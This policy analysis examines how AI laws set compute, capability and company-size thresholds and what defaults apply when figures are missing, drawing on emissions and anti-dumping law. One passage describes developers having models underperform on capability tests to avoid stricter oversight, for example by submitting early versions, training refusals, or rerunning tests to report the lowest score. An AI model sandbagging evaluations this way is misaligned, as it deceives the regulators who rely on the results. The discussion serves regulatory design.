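Whether a rule covers a cluster of older chips can depend on how the rule measures the cluster. An A100 has about a third of the speed of an H100, so 100,000 A100s have a combined peak of 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Their owner would not have had to report the cluster under the American order, even though it could perform 10^26 operations in about 93 days. The separate duty to report the model would still have applied. The draft treaty counts memory as well as speed. If it counted only speed, an owner could keep 50 A100s without supervision, but 17 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each exceed the limit.

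Older chips also can't produce signed records unless someone modifies them. For these, Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years, and on owners' declarations. A company that had resold its chips without keeping the paperwork would still appear to own them, and under a high default it would have to find the buyer or be held responsible for chips it no longer had.

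## Using capability or company size instead

A law can also base duties on what a model can do, how many people use it, or how large its developer is, instead of on training compute. The regulator then needs different evidence, some of which is much easier to check. But developers get new ways to avoid the stricter tier, and the law still needs a default for models that nobody has tested.

### Designation under Annex XIII

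The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk for its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. Annex XIII to the AI Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as the cost, length or energy use of the training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
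- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The first three criteria describe the scale of the training, so a missing compute figure weakens the evidence but does not prevent a designation. The Act does not assign weights to the criteria, and the Commission can update the list without a new law.

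The Act presumes that a model's reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider that sells access online can count these users from its customer accounts, so the figure is far easier to check than training compute. A provider that lets anyone download the weights may have no such accounts, even if many businesses run the model. The presumption also settles only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the stricter tier.

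A designated provider can request reassessment after six months, giving reasons that are objective, detailed and new. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess and upholds the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. For example, a provider designated on 1 March 2027 could ask on 1 September. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again on 1 June 2028. Other models might have overtaken the provider's model long before then.

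Designation can correct a low default, but the Commission must first decide which tests to use and what result counts as matching the most advanced models. The Joint Research Centre's companion to the study by Erben and colleagues deals with identifying high-impact capabilities.

### What a capability test can prove

One large advantage of regulating by capability instead of compute is that anyone with access to a model can test it again. A training run is usually over by the time a regulator asks about it, but the regulator can still test the model without the developer's logs or an agreed rule about synthetic data.

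A test result is much better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't, because a model that fails to break into a test network may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. Hardware records have the opposite weakness. They give only an upper bound on compute, so they can't show that a model crossed the threshold. A developer could therefore use its chip records to show that a model belongs in the lighter tier, and a regulator could use test results to show that it belongs in the stricter one.

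Developers that want to avoid the stricter duties have a reason to make their models underperform on capability tests. They could submit an early version, withhold useful tools or train the model to refuse the test tasks. Training a model to refuse lowers its score but doesn't remove the ability, and a user might regain access to it by fine-tuning the model. The Commission already rejects safeguards as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk tier, and a capability test likewise needs a rule that refusals don't count as a lack of ability.

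A developer may be able to qualify for a lighter tier without altering the model, by repeating the test and submitting the lowest score. Suppose the stricter tier starts at a success rate of 70 per cent on 200 tasks, and the model's true rate is 74 per cent. The model will score below 70 per cent by chance about 9 per cent of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one score below 70 per cent is more than one in three. A regulator can prevent this by running the test itself, or by fixing the number of attempts in advance and requiring the developer to report every result.

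Commercial pressure discourages developers from underperforming on public benchmarks, because customers also use the scores to compare models. That pressure is weaker for models used only internally and for tests of dangerous abilities that few customers want.

### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sorts models by their ability to carry out cyber operations and contains no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days (until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service) to create a classified benchmarking process and decide when a model should count as a "covered frontier model".

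The order gives that decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, and a separate clause leaves it to "the Federal Government" to determine whether a model under development meets it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets the director's power more broadly, as the final say on each model.

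The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer could look for grounds to sue under another law, but the order attaches no compulsory duties to the label it would be contesting.

Because the benchmark is classified, developers cannot look up the tests or the threshold. Under the voluntary framework the order calls for, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and the agencies are to share their assessments "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for an answer. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but also harder for an honest developer to plan ahead or notice a mistake.

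A developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, since the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release. A developer that never submits its model has no duties under the order, so this is also a low default. The classification covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help design biological weapons would not qualify.

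The government has used compulsion as well as voluntary cooperation. In the month of the order, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### Regulating the company

Some risks depend more on how a company operates than on any single model. Poor network security, for example, makes any of the company's models easier to steal. A company may also use models internally for AI research, or build one model out of several others, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. If the duties apply to the company as a whole, the regulator doesn't have to divide the company's compute among its models.

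Company size is also easier to verify. Both the customer and the seller have a record of each sale, and research spending leaves invoices and payrolls. Most of the companies lawmakers have in mind are far above the proposed limits, so the figures do not need to be exact.

American lawmakers usually add a company-size test to a compute threshold instead of replacing the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills often pair a high compute threshold with one for compute cost or revenue. California's SB 53 uses revenue as its second test, and legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

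The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would give revenue a larger role. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a revenue test, unlike the definitions in the state laws, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company below the revenue limit would not be a frontier developer, whatever its compute. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House in July, keeps compute in the definition. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

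A law based on company size alone would not need a compute figure, but it would wrongly cover a car maker that spent a billion dollars on driving software and miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. This is the main reason to keep some test of the model as well.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating the most capable models that combines a lower compute threshold with a minimum company size. It would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if they also meet one of two size tests. Their annual AI revenue has to exceed $500 million, or their yearly budget for AI research and development has to exceed $1 billion. Four hypothetical developers show how this differs from California's law, which counts all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue.

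| Largest model (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? | Status in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | $50 million, all from AI | $200 million | No | No duties |
| 6 × 10^25 | $3 billion, all from AI | $4 billion | Yes | No duties |
| 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Yes | Frontier developer |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $40 billion, of which $20 million from AI | $300 million | No | Large frontier developer |

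The second developer resembles a large company whose efficient methods keep its models below 10^26. McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below that level. The proposal has a spending test because a well-funded laboratory, like the third developer, may have nothing to sell yet.

The proposal would also make compute easier to verify in the cases that matter most. If a large developer's model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator needs an estimate accurate to about 10 per cent to place it correctly below a threshold of 10^26. With a threshold of 10^25, the regulator could underestimate the compute by a factor of almost nine and still place the model correctly above it. A single model above the threshold would also bring the whole company under the rules, and the company's regular risk reports would then have to cover every model it offers to outsiders.

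Anthropic's scope provisions include no rule for unknown compute, so the ordinary burden of proof would presumably produce a low default, as it does in California. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

In October, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs that richer companies could absorb more easily than smaller developers. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times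 higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Sacks has a point about the compute threshold on its own. At 2 dollars per chip-hour and the speed and utilisation used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about 14 million dollars, which many start-ups can afford. But the June framework would cover a start-up only if it also met one of the two size tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as likely to be covered.

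Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, had made the same argument before Sacks's October post, telling WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars to develop and a handful of promising start-ups could reach the limits. Sacks's "eventually" is more plausible for those start-ups than for ordinary small firms. Anthropic would raise the revenue limit with inflation, but AI revenue may grow much faster than prices.

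Anthropic does not appear to have answered Sacks directly on the threshold. In August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, did not include the compute threshold among the four main criticisms he named when responding to critics of the draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his response.

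The bill may not have the same size limit as the framework. Cimino said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that it has the same limit. But the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the limit to the framework and does not quote one from the bill. If the bill has only the compute threshold, Sacks's objection is much stronger.

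The published accounts of the bill do not mention a rule for unknown compute either. A regulator might be unable to add one later, because the bill's rulemaking powers are "almost nonexistent", according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The size limit could also remove some existing duties. A Californian developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $300 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending has to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents. If the bill kept the framework's limit and overrode those state rules, that developer would have neither duty. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the parts of the bill that override state law.

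### Splitting companies and timing revenue

A size limit gives companies a reason to split up. A developer earning $900 million could move half of its business into a second company, leaving each with $450 million. California prevents the simplest version of this by counting a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. Anthropic's scope provisions do not mention affiliates.

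Counting affiliates does not help when the companies are independent. A laboratory could license its model to an unrelated distributor for 100 million dollars a year while the distributor earned 2 billion dollars a year from customers. The laboratory would be below the revenue limit, and the distributor would not have trained a model. The spending test in Anthropic's proposal would still cover the laboratory if it spent more than a billion dollars a year on research.

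Ownership records make hidden links between companies easier to find. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose who ultimately owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But a company that had split up to avoid being classed as large would not be on the register, so the disclosure requirement would be more useful if it also covered smaller frontier developers.

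California's revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that expects to earn 510 million dollars could postpone a 15-million-dollar sale from December to January and avoid the large tier for another year. The sale would then count toward the next year's revenue, so a growing company could not keep doing this for long.

Fast growth is probably a bigger problem than deliberate delay. If a developer earns $480 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, California will not treat it as large until January 2028. Throughout 2027, it could release some of the most capable models in the world without a safety framework. A law could shorten the gap by multiplying the most recent quarter's revenue by four, but it might then cover a small company that had one unusually good quarter.

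The definitions of AI revenue and research spending can also be disputed. Google may earn money from AI through search advertising, and it is unclear how much of that revenue to attribute to AI. Under a spending test, regulators have to separate research from ordinary product development. These disputes resemble the ones about which operations count as training, but they matter less for companies many times larger than the limit.

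### Keeping compute as a first filter

The argument over dropping compute thresholds began before 2026. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he questioned whether regulation should depend on compute and cost rather than on a model's actual risks. That autumn, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that compute should remain a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also argue.

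Cost is the main reason to use training compute to choose which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough test of dangerous capabilities costs 300,000 dollars. Testing them all would cost 300 million dollars, while testing only the 40 with the most compute would cost 12 million. If developers pay for the tests, requiring every model to pass one would be hardest on start-ups, which Sacks wants to protect. But a compute threshold will miss a small model with dangerous abilities.

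Transformer objects that nobody can count a model's users before release. This is a fair criticism of the EU's reach criterion, but it applies less to company size, because an established company's revenue and research budget are known before it trains its next model.

The article is less convincing when it argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to the government about it. A developer can train a model openly and understate only the total compute, and a run near 10^25 FLOP costs far less than hundreds of millions.

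A capability test can address this weakness without replacing the filter. If 60 of the 1,000 models had unverifiable compute figures, the regulator could require tests of those as well as the 40 above the threshold. That would raise the cost from 12 million dollars to 30 million, a tenth of the cost of testing them all. Developers with good records would avoid the extra tests, and a developer that had lost its records could still show what its model could do.

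## Default values in emissions and trade law: how firms have responded

Compute thresholds are too new to show how developers respond to a default value. Older pollution and trade rules also assign a number to a firm whose own figure is missing or unverifiable, and there is more evidence of how firms respond to them. Three such rules cover gaps in the emissions data of American power plants, factories that export to the EU without verified emissions data, and exporters that the United States accuses of selling too cheaply.

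### Missing readings at American power plants

Plants in the US Acid Rain Program need one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Coal-fired plants measure their emissions with monitors in the chimney, under Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. When a monitor breaks down or fails a quality test, the plant has to report a substitute value for every missing hour. The value depends on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability, which EPA (2021), an analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines as

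availability = (operating hours with valid data / all operating hours) × 100.

The calculation covers the last 8,760 operating hours, equal to a year of non-stop running, and goes back at most three years.

eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the substitution rules. The plant fills a short gap with the average of the readings just before and just after it. A gap counts as short if it lasts up to 24 hours at a plant with at least 95 per cent availability, or up to 8 hours at a plant with 90 to 95 per cent. For longer gaps the plant has to use a high value from its own past readings, and below 80 per cent availability it has to use the highest concentration it could possibly produce.

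Suppose a monitor fails for 30 hours. The readings before and after average 200 parts per million (ppm), and at that concentration the plant emits one ton an hour. Over the last 720 valid hours, a tenth of the readings were above 240 ppm, a twentieth above 260, and the highest was 320. The maximum potential concentration is 800 ppm.

| Availability | Substitute for a 30-hour gap | Value (ppm) | Tons reported |
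|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 240 | 36 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile, or the average if higher | 260 | 39 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 320 | 48 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 800 | 120 |

The plant probably emitted about 30 tons. It gives up six extra allowances if its record is good and 90 if its record is very poor. If the gap had lasted six hours, a plant in either of the top two bands would have reported 200 ppm and lost nothing.

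Monitor availability falls slowly. A plant with a perfect record and a full year of data can lose 438 hours, about 18 days, before availability drops below 95 per cent, and 73 days before it drops below 80. But the plant recalculates availability every hour, so an outage becomes more expensive the longer the plant leaves the monitor broken.

A plant can also reduce the two harshest substitute values if it shows that its sulphur-removal equipment was working during the gap. It may then base the substitute on the highest readings taken with that equipment running. Small oil and gas units with very low emissions can choose a simpler method, according to EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2024). This method probably overstates their emissions, and a unit that chooses it must use it for every pollutant, so it cannot pick the method that gives the lower figure for each one.

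Plants rarely need substitute values. EPA (2021) examined 181 million hourly values from 2015 to 2019 and found that plants had measured 99.4 per cent of them. For sulphur dioxide, plants used substitutes in 0.9 per cent of hours, and those most likely to overstate emissions in 0.2 per cent or less. At the end of 2020, the median sulphur dioxide monitor had an availability of 99.8 per cent.

The EPA says that plants have an incentive to avoid the harsher substitute values. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the plants also have to pass regular quality tests and the EPA did not compare them with plants under milder rules. Across all the measurements, 42 per cent of the values substituted for missing data were in the tier most likely to overstate emissions.

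### Mark-ups in the EU's carbon border levy

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers for the greenhouse gases that foreign producers emitted in making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers owe one certificate per tonne of carbon dioxide, at a price based on the EU's carbon market. The price for the third quarter of 2026 was 82.32 euros, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026).

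An importer without verified emissions data uses a default value, usually the average for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* lists the mark-up as 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028. Fertilisers have a mark-up of only 1 per cent, which a European commissioner described as an exceptional measure to avoid price increases (S&P Global, 2025).

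Without a mark-up on default values, producers with above-average emissions would pay less if they did not prove their actual emissions. According to the Commission's reasoning, as reproduced in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), the mark-up was meant to allow for factories that emit more than their national average. The Commission did not trust foreign data on individual factories, so it based the mark-up on how far factories in the EU differ from the EU average. It phased the mark-up in because there might be too few verifiers at first.

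The table shows how much more an importer would pay per tonne of steel by using the default value instead of verified data. It assumes a national average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and a constant certificate price. It excludes verification costs and the deduction for free allowances that EU producers receive.

| Producer's true emissions (tonnes per tonne of steel) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
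|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €58 more | €74 more | €91 more |
| 2.3 | €8 less | €8 more | €25 more |
| 3.0 | €66 less | €49 less | €33 less |

As the mark-up rises, the middle producer gains a reason to prove its emissions, but in 2028 the dirtiest producer is still better off without proof. In Grossman's model, buyers avoid this problem by assuming that an unlabelled box has the worst possible contents. The Commission makes a milder assumption, so some of the highest emitters can use it to avoid reporting their actual emissions.

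The European Commission assumes higher emissions when producers could use gaps in the data to hide them. If a country has no reliable data for a product, the default is the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product. An earlier plan would have used the highest-emitting factories in the EU, but the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) notes that for some goods even those are cleaner than most foreign competitors. If a producer cannot identify the country where an input material was made, the default is that of the country with the highest emissions. The Commission wrote this rule to stop producers from claiming not to know a material's origin when its country had a high default.

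### What importers reported during the trial period

From October 2023 to the end of 2025, EU importers had to report emissions but did not have to pay for them. For the first three quarters they could use default values freely, and only 8 to 11 per cent of reports gave actual emissions, according to the European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). The rest used default values or marked the actual values as unavailable.

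From the third quarter of 2024, an importer without actual values had to show that it had tried to get them. The share with actual values jumped to 46 per cent that quarter and reached 53 per cent by the second quarter of 2025. For consignments of more than 1,000 tonnes, it rose from 25–31 per cent to 90–93 per cent.

The Commission credits its efforts to inform importers. Those efforts probably helped, but the large jump came in the quarter when the free choice ended, which suggests that the rule mattered more. The Commission alternates between "imports" and "importers", so it is unclear which it counted. More seriously, nobody had verified the emissions, so the trial shows only that importers will supply numbers, correct or not, when a default becomes harder to use.

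For the paying phase, the Commission dropped the test of whether an importer had tried to obtain actual data. Keeping it would have meant setting conditions, collecting evidence from importers and foreign factories, and assessing it. HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* confirms that importers can now choose freely between actual and default values. The mark-up on default values is meant to encourage them to use actual ones instead. The same default therefore applies whether a factory refuses to share its data or cannot find a verifier. The United Kingdom's levy, which starts in January 2027, will also have a mark-up of 10 per cent for everything except fertilisers. According to SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026), the government's guiding principle is that a default should give no advantage over actual data.

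### Producers that cannot get verified

Default values meant to encourage firms to verify their emissions work badly when verification is unavailable. S&P Global's *European steel sector reels from carbon border tax hit* (2026) reported that Eurometal's president complained in January 2026 that national bodies would not accredit verifiers until July. SteelOrbis' *Jerónimo Casas* (2026) reported that SGS, a large inspection company, was still waiting in late September for decisions on its applications. A representative of Ferrexpo, a mining company, told the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN that Ukraine had no accredited verifiers and that EU verifiers were reluctant to travel there during the war. Ukrainian companies therefore had to use the high defaults, however clean their production was.

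EURANIMI, an association of metal importers, asked for three more months to complete verification, partly to protect small and medium-sized firms. It estimated costs of up to 100 euros per tonne of metal with verified emissions and 600 to 800 euros with defaults, according to SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension as verification bottlenecks create uncertainties* (2026). The default figure cannot be typical of ordinary steel, because at the certificate price of early 2026 it implies 8 to 11 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal, while the British default for a common type of hot-rolled coil is about 3.5.

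Verification still burdens small producers, because the first one requires a visit to the factory, and much of its cost does not depend on how much the factory exports. If a visit costs 20,000 euros and verified data save 58 euros per tonne, as for the cleanest producer in the table, the factory has to export about 350 tonnes a year to recover the cost. SGS's Jerónimo Casas described a cheaper option, in which a factory has its own emissions verified and uses defaults only for the materials it buys.

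Even using default values was too expensive for small importers. The Commission had estimated that the paperwork would still cost them 5,440 to 6,900 euros a year, while the median importer of less than 50 tonnes a year bought goods worth about 1,600 euros. The EU therefore exempted importers of up to 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers. The Commission expected this to exempt 182,000 importers, or 91 per cent, who accounted for only 0.73 per cent of the emissions. The limit applies to the annual total, so an importer cannot qualify by splitting a large order into small consignments.

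Mistakes in the defaults also cost firms money. In January 2026, a steel trader warned the Commission that the values for Taiwanese stainless steel looked copied from other countries. In July, the Commission corrected the Taiwanese figures and blamed transcription errors. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026) lists other errors, including missing values that had left products from Albania, Gabon, Zambia and elsewhere with defaults at least as high as the correct ones. The correction applied retroactively, which works for a bill that importers have not yet paid, but a company that had done months of unnecessary risk assessment on an AI model could not get the work back.

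### Facts available and adverse inferences in anti-dumping law

In trade law, dumping usually means selling goods abroad for less than at home. If a product sells for $120 in the exporter's own country and $100 in the United States, the dumping margin is $20 / $100, or 20 per cent, and the United States can add a duty of that size. The Commerce Department calculates margins from exporters' answers to detailed questionnaires, and its officials visit companies to check their records.

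Under Section 1677e of Title 19 of the US Code, the Commerce Department uses "facts otherwise available" when necessary information is missing, late or unverifiable. It may choose facts that hurt the exporter only if it also finds that the exporter did not act "to the best of its ability".

Suppose an exporter has no usable records of its freight costs, which the department subtracts from the American price. That price is $110 before the subtraction, and comparable exporters pay $4 for freight on average and $10 at most. The margin is ($120 − $106) / $106, or 13 per cent, if the department uses the average, and 20 per cent if it uses the highest figure. An exporter that refuses to answer can face a much higher margin, because the department may take the entire margin from the petition, the complaint in which American competitors allege dumping.

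A neighbouring provision, section 1677m, protects exporters that try to comply. The department has to tell an exporter when its answer is deficient and, where practicable, give it a chance to correct the answer. An exporter that promptly explains why it cannot answer in the required form can propose a different one, and the department has to consider the exporter's difficulties, particularly if the company is small.

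A Japanese steelmaker told the department that it could not supply a figure for converting between two measures of weight, and later found that it could. In *Nippon Steel v United States* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld an adverse inference against the company. The court held that an exporter must do "the maximum it is able to do". Honest mistakes are excusable, but carelessness and inadequate record-keeping are not, and the department does not have to prove that the exporter meant to deceive it.

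This standard would suit compute records. A developer that deleted its training logs after a law required it to keep them would count as uncooperative, while one that trained its model before the law existed would not. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model could show that it had asked the original provider for the compute figure. The Commission found this kind of inquiry too burdensome for the carbon levy, but the levy originally covered about 200,000 importers. Far fewer companies train models near 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could examine each doubtful case.

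Deciding what to do is harder when a third party holds the evidence. In *Mueller Comercial v United States* (2014), an exporter had cooperated but one of its suppliers had not. The court accepted that the department could consider whether the exporter could press its supplier to cooperate, as long as accuracy remained the main aim. By that reasoning, a large cloud customer might have to insist on compute records, but a small firm that had downloaded a model's weights could hardly force the developer to disclose anything.

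### How high an adverse rate can go

Anti-dumping duties based on adverse facts can be many times the duties on exporters that cooperate. The US Department of Commerce gave the Thai shrimp exporter in *Gallant Ocean v United States* (2010) a rate of 57.64 per cent, about ten times the average for cooperating exporters. Bruce Blonigen found in *Evolving Discretionary Practices of U.S. Antidumping Activity* (2006) that average American dumping margins rose from about 15 per cent in the early 1980s to more than 60 per cent by 2000. He attributed most of the rise to the department's discretionary practices, including facts available. The department used these practices more often, and each use came to add more to the margin.

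The courts have justified high rates with the same reasoning as Grossman's apple example. In *Rhone Poulenc v United States* (1990), the appeals court reasoned that an exporter whose current margin was below its highest past margin would have supplied the data to prove it. That inference is fair for an exporter with good records and large American sales, but weaker for one that sells so little in the United States that answering the questionnaire costs more than the duty.

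Courts also limited the adverse rates the department could choose. In *De Cecco v United States* (2000), which concerned Italian pasta, the appeals court held that an adverse rate should be a reasonable estimate of the exporter's actual rate, with some increase to deter others from refusing to cooperate. In the shrimp case, it rejected the 57.64 per cent rate because the department had not tied it to the exporter's real business. Congress loosened these limits in 2015. The department may now choose the highest available rate if the circumstances of the exporter's failure to cooperate justify it, without estimating what the rate would otherwise have been. It must still corroborate a figure from a petition as far as practicable.

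Exporters that the department did not investigate individually generally pay an average rate that excludes rates based entirely on facts available, so one company's refusal to provide data does not raise the duty for the rest. Similarly, if a regulator estimated a model's undisclosed compute from other developers' figures, it should leave out any figure that was itself a penalty.

### Graduated values for a training run

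A regulator could adapt the power-plant rule to training logs by filling in only the missing hours and using higher substitute values as the gaps grew. Suppose a developer used 6,400 of the chips from the earlier examples for 40 days at a true utilisation of 40 per cent, for a total of 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In its surviving logs, a tenth of the utilisation readings are above 45 per cent and the highest is 55 per cent.

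| Share of chip-hours with valid logs | Utilisation assumed for the rest | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 45% (90th percentile) | 8.9 × 10^24 | No |
| 85% | 55% (highest reading) | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 75% | 100% (physical maximum) | 1.22 × 10^25 | Yes |

An accidental gap of a few per cent in its logs would not push this developer into the stricter tier, but losing a quarter of them would. The EU's fallback for modified models has no such tiers, because a modifier that cannot estimate the original model's compute must use a fixed threshold.

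Regulators also need to take care over whether a substitute value should be high or low. Part 75 assigns high values for sulphur dioxide but low ones for oxygen, because a low oxygen reading raises the plant's calculated fuel use. For training compute, the strict assumption is a high figure for a developer's own training run but a low one for a model that someone else modifies, because the modifier's limit is a third of the original model's compute.

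### Where the comparison breaks down

In all three older regimes, a firm owes more as the number it reports rises. Every extra ton of sulphur dioxide requires another allowance, so even a small overstatement gives the plant a reason to repair its monitor. A compute threshold has no effect until the total crosses it. At the utilisation used here, a model with a true total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would reach only 7.5 × 10^24 if every log were missing and the regulator assumed peak speed throughout, so its developer would lose nothing by keeping no logs. But a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 would cross the threshold if logs were missing for 1 per cent of its chip-hours and the regulator assumed peak speed for those.

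Graduated default values therefore encourage mainly developers near the threshold to keep records, unless the duties also increase in steps. To get records from other developers, a regulator would still have to fine those that keep none.

The two cases also differ in timing. A power plant's monitor works again after a repair, and the readings before and after the gap help to fill it. If nobody logged a training run, there are no neighbouring readings to use once it is over. The plant's data availability also recovers as new readings come in, whereas the developer can only keep better records for its next model. A regulator could score each developer's record-keeping across several models, but a company that trains one large model a year would take years to earn a useful score.

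Anti-dumping law is closer to AI regulation in this respect, because its investigators also work after the fact from the company's own records. But exporters already keep invoices and accounts for tax and ordinary business, and buyers usually have copies of the invoices. An AI developer may have the only record of which operations trained which model. Commerce officials can also compare an exporter with competitors that sell similar goods at similar prices, whereas two AI models with similar abilities may have used very different amounts of compute.
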